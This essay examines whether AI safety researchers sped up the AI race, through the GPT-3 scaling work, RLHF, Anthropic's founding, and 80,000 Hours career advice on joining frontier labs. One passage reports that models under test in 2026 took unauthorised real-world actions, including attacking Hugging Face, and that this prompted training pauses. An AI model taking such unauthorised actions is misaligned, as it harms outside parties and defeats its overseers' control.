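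The next fall of 11 per cent costs ten times as much again, but some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude and showed no sign of bending. The return on research spending is usually uncertain, but here a laboratory could work out in advance roughly how much a tenfold larger budget would reduce the loss. It couldn't predict which new skills would come with the improvement, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress on loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

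They also advised developers with ten times the computing power to make their models about five times larger and use only twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this conclusion with leading to large models such as GPT-3.

Hao's description of the scaling-law research as a safety project rests on who did the work. Amodei guided it, and four of the scaling-law paper's ten authors (Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown) later helped found Anthropic. The paper's introduction presents the work as a scientific question and gives no safety motive. People who fear AGI have reason to want forecasts of AI progress, but so does anyone deciding how many chips to buy.

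### GPT-3

According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but delay releasing it, so that a long lead would give his researchers time to make it safe before less careful competitors caught up. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and he wanted to use all of them at once, at a time when a model trained on a few dozen chips counted as large. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some argued for growing more gradually. Amodei prevailed with the support of Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the boldest possible bet.

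*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described the result, GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind, and took roughly a hundred times as much computing as GPT-2. Its most valuable property was flexibility. Earlier models usually needed thousands of examples and further training for each new task. GPT-3 could often translate, answer questions or do three-digit sums from a few examples in its prompt, so one model could serve many customers.

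The first half of Amodei's plan had worked, and OpenAI had a more powerful model. The second half failed when the company began selling access to the model in June 2020. OpenAI had also published its methods and results, which made it less likely to keep a long lead. Safety researchers had much less say over what OpenAI did with its models than over how fast it built them.

Code generation came out of the same work. GPT-3 could write simple programs, and OpenAI trained its descendants on public source code to make Codex, which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot in 2021. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason for the project. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao gives no safety reason for it, though a safety researcher might study such systems because an AI that programs well could help build its successor.

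### "The Divorce" and the case for Anthropic

Hao calls the departure of Amodei and his allies, around the end of 2020, "The Divorce". They thought Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal and often told people what they wanted to hear. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that Amodei saw this as "alarming, immoral behavior" that could put humanity at risk. Elsewhere in the book, she writes that the split was also about power, because Amodei wanted to develop AI according to his own values.

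The scaling laws had encouraged OpenAI to build GPT-3, and the researchers who wrote them up also concluded from them that a competitor had to start soon. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that the cost of training leading models would keep going up, so if they wanted to start a company, "we're on a clock".

Anthropic defends building such models by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Its researchers can then study the most capable models, which may have problems that smaller ones lack. Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices and governments later turn them into law.

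In March 2023 Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish its work on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and kept it for research. Holding Claude back was real restraint, and it meant that Anthropic did not start the race for consumers. But in April 2023 the press obtained a document in which Anthropic told investors that it planned a model ten times more capable than the best then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Hao concludes that Anthropic differed from OpenAI only in style, but this doesn't account for its temporary delay in releasing Claude.

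### "Moderate accelerationists"

In 2025 a critic inside the safety community used Hao's reporting to make a harsher argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The critic called the researchers who went on to lead Anthropic "moderate accelerationists" who had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, published methods that others could copy, and then founded a company that made the competition worse. The critic guessed that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, but also said that the post was not a balanced analysis and that Sutskever, Radford and others outside the safety group had shared in the work.

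Hao's book gives some strong evidence that they did. Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft opposed to investing in OpenAI, until an enlarged GPT-2 won him over in April 2019, just enough for the $1 billion deal to go ahead. Irving moved to DeepMind that October and circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, which argued for larger language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. So work by safety researchers helped bring in OpenAI's largest investor, and one of them took the argument for scaling to the company's main rival.

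An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee didn't list the errors, so the reply is hard to assess. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, accepted that it was fair to criticise him for funding something he feared, but said the founders could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists. His argument is plausible for Anthropic in 2021, after GPT-3 had shown what the founders could do, but it doesn't apply to their earlier work at OpenAI.

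The best objection was that if everyone who worries about AI risk refuses to build advanced models, the people who worry least will build them. The commenter thought this would do more harm than a small delay would do good. That depends on how long the delay would be and on whether worried employees change what a company does. On the second point, the release of GPT-3 is discouraging.

### Yudkowsky's introduction

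People who worried about AI helped launch DeepMind, an AGI company, before OpenAI existed. According to Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk. In 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at a conference that Yudkowsky had organised. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel at a party in Thiel's townhouse, and Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, putting in $2.25 million. Google later bought DeepMind, the rival that OpenAI's founders feared.

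Altman later wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". It was a joke at the expense of a man who wanted to shut down Altman's industry. Yudkowsky did inspire people who built AGI companies, and he introduced Hassabis and Legg to an investor. But he didn't build the models, and the pair might well have found another investor, though few people were funding AGI in 2010.

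### Would it have happened anyway?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his part in developing RLHF. He argued that it mattered little to profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it once it did matter. His 2017 paper supports the second claim, since it followed the same basic approach as work that other researchers had published in 2012 and 2014. He also thought that holding RLHF back would mostly have delayed progress until a more sudden jump later.

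He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but outside the top ten.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He thought RLHF was the main reason for its success, while Christiano and others gave more credit to a stronger underlying model and a free, convenient chat window. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in February 2023 that he called it economically unviable.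 An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF, but the observer's guess is weak evidence.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the total effect. Habryka estimated all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion was between 2 and 5 per cent of it. Christiano accepted that, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money would do several times more damage than ordinary AI spending because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

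The estimates of days, weeks and years conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different things. Christiano estimated a few days for one person's work and a few weeks for one product launch, while the critic estimated a few years for the existence of OpenAI. None of these estimates measures the combined effect of safety researchers. The largest part of that effect probably came through GPT-3, where Amodei mattered much more than Christiano. Christiano was also judging his own work, and he and Habryka were writing within a few months of ChatGPT's release, before the size of the boom was clear.

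The sizes of earlier models offer a rough check. Brown and colleagues list 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2, then 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion for models that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft built over the following year. These companies, which were not acting out of fear of AGI, increased model size elevenfold. If the trend had continued, some company would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI did. This estimate probably understates OpenAI's influence, because Nvidia's model copied the design of GPT-2, and because the expense of another tenfold increase is much harder to justify before anyone has shown what the larger model can do.

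The main ideas behind these models owed little to the safety community either. As Christiano pointed out in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, language researchers at Google invented the transformer, and Radford's method of training it on text had no connection with alignment. Sutskever had believed in scale since 2012, when he helped build an image-recognition network that beat its rivals partly through greater computing power. He asked for more processors in 2017, well before the scaling laws. That same year, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published a study showing that error falls predictably as training data grows.

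Although Google had the transformer, the researchers and the computers, Hao reports that its leaders refused to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. She writes that Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, had urged his division to do so. Companies in China also held back until ChatGPT showed that such models could make money. Hao told Hendrix that DeepMind had talked about AGI without treating it as a race or as something that needed enormous scale, and that OpenAI's expansion "kicked off an entire industry-wide race".

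Hao's account of the timing is persuasive and good evidence that OpenAI brought the race forward. Safety researchers share responsibility because they were central to two of the most important steps, GPT-3 and the demonstration for Gates. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI as a whole advanced the race by a year or two and that the safety researchers' share was some months, though nobody can measure either figure well. The argument that somebody else would have done it eventually is a weak defence. Christiano himself wrote that "Doing things sooner matters a lot", since that is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering.

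The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that there would have been no race without safety researchers. For that to be true, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies would have had to keep enlarging their models for years without any of them realizing that the results were worth selling. Google had already described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and had chosen not to release it.

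## What does the argument imply for someone choosing whether to work at an AI company?

Hao gives no career advice in *Gods and Demons*, the chapter where she deals most directly with people who joined AI companies to make them safer. Readers have to infer what it implies about taking such a job, and the obvious inference is discouraging. If safety staff make a company look trustworthy, and their research ends up in its products, then another conscientious employee may simply help the company succeed. This argument is much stronger against some jobs than others.

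Hao writes that EA and AI safety forums urged people to join the major laboratories "to shape and mold their trajectory". The most prominent formal guidance is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), published by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that MacAskill co-founded. In the original June 2023 version, 80,000 Hours said that "many" roles had high potential to reduce risk and listed the chance to shape a laboratory's approach to governance as one attraction.

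80,000 Hours revised the article in August 2024 because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about these companies (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024). It changed "many" to "some" in the list of attractions. It also now says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, which gives less weight to the motive that Hao describes.

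80,000 Hours' overall verdict on working at an AI company is "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, governance, release policy and information security. It advises readers to avoid most others, including making models larger, product, marketing, communications, fundraising and sales, unless they trust the company's leaders a great deal. This is far from a general call to join, though 80,000 Hours has not substantially revised the advice since 2024.

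### Forty times better

The calculation that Hao mocks in *Gods and Demons* matters here because one of its steps, the discount for good that would have happened anyway, reappears in the case for taking a job at an AI company. In one line, MacAskill's sum was:

2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40

The answer depends heavily on its inputs. If the graduate could get a job at one of the better charities, the tenfold advantage disappears and the ratio is 4. If other donors would have paid for half of the funded work anyway, the ratio is 20. The calculation also leaves out any harm done by the lucrative job. The usual excuse is replaceability, the idea that somebody else would have done the job, and the harm, anyway.

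People make the same argument about AI companies, and it is easy to misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job does 10 units of good through safety work and 12 units of harm by speeding up AI, and that nine times out of ten an equally careful person would otherwise fill it. Someone who discounts only the harm gets 10 − 1.2, or 8.8 units of good, and the job looks excellent. But the good must be discounted too, because the replacement would have done the same safety work. The effect of taking the job is then 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, which is a smaller harm but still a harm.

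The result changes if the replacement would be worse. If that person would do only 5 units of good and the same 12 of harm, leaving the job to them results in an expected net harm of 6.3 units, so taking it is better by 4.3. The case for taking the job therefore depends on who else would get it, which is hard for an applicant to know. Anthropic's case for building frontier models has the same form, with companies in place of people.

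80,000 Hours gives other reasons to reject the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. An employer usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the successful applicant will probably do more harm than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case each extra recruit adds to the work that gets done.

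An anonymous adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes estimated the size of that extra work. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about 1/6,000, or 0.017 per cent, to the field. The adviser thought the benefits to safety could easily be larger. But the people who can get jobs at frontier companies are not average conference authors. Christiano guessed that his own effect on AI progress was a few tenths of a per cent, roughly 20 times as high.

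### What the sum leaves out

Safety research can improve products, as RLHF did. 80,000 Hours accepts that RLHF arguably sped up the field, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall.

An employee can also lend credibility to an employer. On the day of Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, Daniela Amodei stressed the company's "safety-first" culture from the Nasdaq stage, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Employees who have worried about AI for years make that claim more believable in a way that replacements who had never thought about the subject would not. This drawback is therefore greatest for the people the forums encouraged to apply.

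The job can also affect the person doing it. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", meaning pay so good that people stay longer than they think they should, and of colleagues the company selected for believing in its decisions. The organization expects some recruits to start taking the risks less seriously.

Testimony from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, suggests a different kind of drift. He said the company's staff understood the stakes well. He told *Time* that they kept working because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted the race as a fact and tried to do their own part safely. If he is right, a recruit could remain frightened of AI and still stop asking whether to build it.

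### The board that fired Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to restrain the company by removing Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him: Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and two outsiders with an interest in AI safety, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever had collected complaints about him, many of them from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work, and said they had wanted to help the company achieve its mission.

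The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted only five days. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. When Altman came back, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

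*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, blames the drift on "superstakeholders", people such as employees and business partners who hold a large stake in a company's future profits. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders, but it could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computers, and the staff and Microsoft both stood to gain from growth. The chapter predicts similar pressure at Anthropic, where a trust with a public-benefit purpose chooses most of the board.

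Money was probably only part of the reason employees backed Altman. The directors barely explained themselves, and many employees trusted him more than a board they hardly knew. Together, the employees had far more power than the people formally in charge. One safety researcher who threatens to leave has very little power, though several hundred could probably stop a launch. In 2023, however, the staff used their power to bring Altman back.

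The following spring, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power but, according to 80,000 Hours, reportedly never provided it. After the resignations, the company dissolved the team.

### When companies have held back

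People working inside AI companies have had some success with policy. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which sets safety requirements that become stricter as models become more capable. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted similar frameworks within about a year. Their adoption of these frameworks is the best evidence for Amodei's "race to the top", although companies can later change their own policies.

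Companies have delayed models too. Anthropic kept the first Claude for research in 2022. In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). It isn't clear who at OpenAI prompted that decision.

Both companies took steps to pause training that summer, after models being tested took unauthorised actions in the real world, including attacking the AI company Hugging Face. But Nolan (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. The pauses are evidence that a company will stop for a while after something goes wrong, but only weak evidence that safety staff can make it stop beforehand.

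Employees' successful objections may stay confidential, while resignations are often very public, so outsiders probably see too few of the successes. This is a reason not to conclude from the public record that working inside a company is useless, but it gives an applicant little help in deciding.

### Leaving and staying in 2026

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the resignation post that Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He thought Anthropic was locked in a race because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. He asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, which they could do without resigning.

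80,000 Hours tells most readers to avoid work such as pretraining, so Coxon's exit does not count against its advice on safety jobs. Joe Benton's exit does to some extent, because he worked on Anthropic's safety team. He left in August to join METR, which tests AI models, so that he could help outsiders check AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that governments are unlikely to impose restraint while only the companies can see what their systems do.

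David Robinson knew OpenAI's safety process well. He spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an *Atlantic* essay that October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error and that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted OpenAI to be as rigorous as a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson's criticism of fixing each problem after it appears.

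Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly with much of what Coxon said and stayed in his job. Nolan reports that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. His estimate alone doesn't settle what he should do, although many people find it absurd to hold that view and keep the job, because someone may work close to a danger in order to reduce it. The choice depends on whether his work lowers the risk by more than it helps Anthropic to raise it, which his estimate doesn't measure.

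Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, thinks most people who prioritize safety should leave frontier AI companies. In *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026), published on 8 October, he grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that each company must win the race because only it will behave morally. He also admits that for years he played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe his own research was harmless. He was a university professor at the time, so this kind of self-deception evidently isn't limited to people who work at frontier companies.

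Bengio is also recruiting readers for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. This gives him an interest in their decision, but it also makes his advice more practical, because a researcher who leaves has somewhere to go. His case is strongest if many people leave together. If only the most worried employees leave, one at a time, the companies may lose their internal critics without slowing down.

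### Effective altruism and Anthropic's shares

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That day, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement could not be relied on to stop the industry, because it had too many ties to the companies and was too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wanted "humanists" to take the lead instead.

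The financial ties are now large. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). That is about a thousand times the $100 million or so that EA-backed funders put into AI safety research in 2021. By late November, the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion, which would cut the founders' pledge to roughly $75 billion. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares, and charities working on global health and animal welfare, two of the causes MacAskill named in 2018, are hoping for some of the money. Nobody knows how much EA causes will receive, but any charity that plans around these gifts has a reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

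An Anthropic employee who gives away most of a fortune is doing what MacAskill recommended in 2013. The awkward difference is that the donations grow when the company succeeds in the AI race, which many of the donors fear.

People who give career advice have these ties too. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, which 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote. People also move between these organisations. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

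These links are a good reason to get a second opinion from someone without a stake. They don't show that the advice is wrong, and 80,000 Hours became more wary of the companies while the links existed. Williams's charge is less convincing against the wider AI safety community, which has split. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the offering.

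### Telling one job from another

An applicant can first consider what the job would mainly produce. Protecting a model from theft is probably useful even at a careless company, but promoting such a company is probably harmful. The role may also change during hiring or afterwards. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied to work on catastrophic risk, and it advises employees to watch for changes in their duties.

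An applicant can also ask what would happen if they objected to a release. Some employees can delay it, or at least make a senior executive overrule them in writing, while others write a report that accompanies it. Robinson's experience suggests that even a senior person in charge of such reports may not change how a company works. A job outside the companies can offer more influence than it seems to. Government institutes pay less and find it harder to recruit, so an applicant who turns one down is less likely to be replaced by someone equally good.

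Leverage is less useful to employees who can't talk about what they see. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or admitting that they had signed. It dropped the practice after a public outcry. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr) describes them as safety researchers in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but said it mattered a great deal what kind of information the three had handled. An applicant should read the confidentiality terms before signing and ask whether they allow employees to warn a regulator.

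Finally, owning shares in the company creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of theirs on the first day of trading, but many must keep most of the rest until the spring of 2027, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Until then, an employee whose public warning hurt the company could also lose a great deal of money. Promising the shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict, since a donor who wants to buy malaria nets also wants the price to rise. 80,000 Hours advises people who take these jobs to keep savings and friends outside the company, so that they are able to resign.
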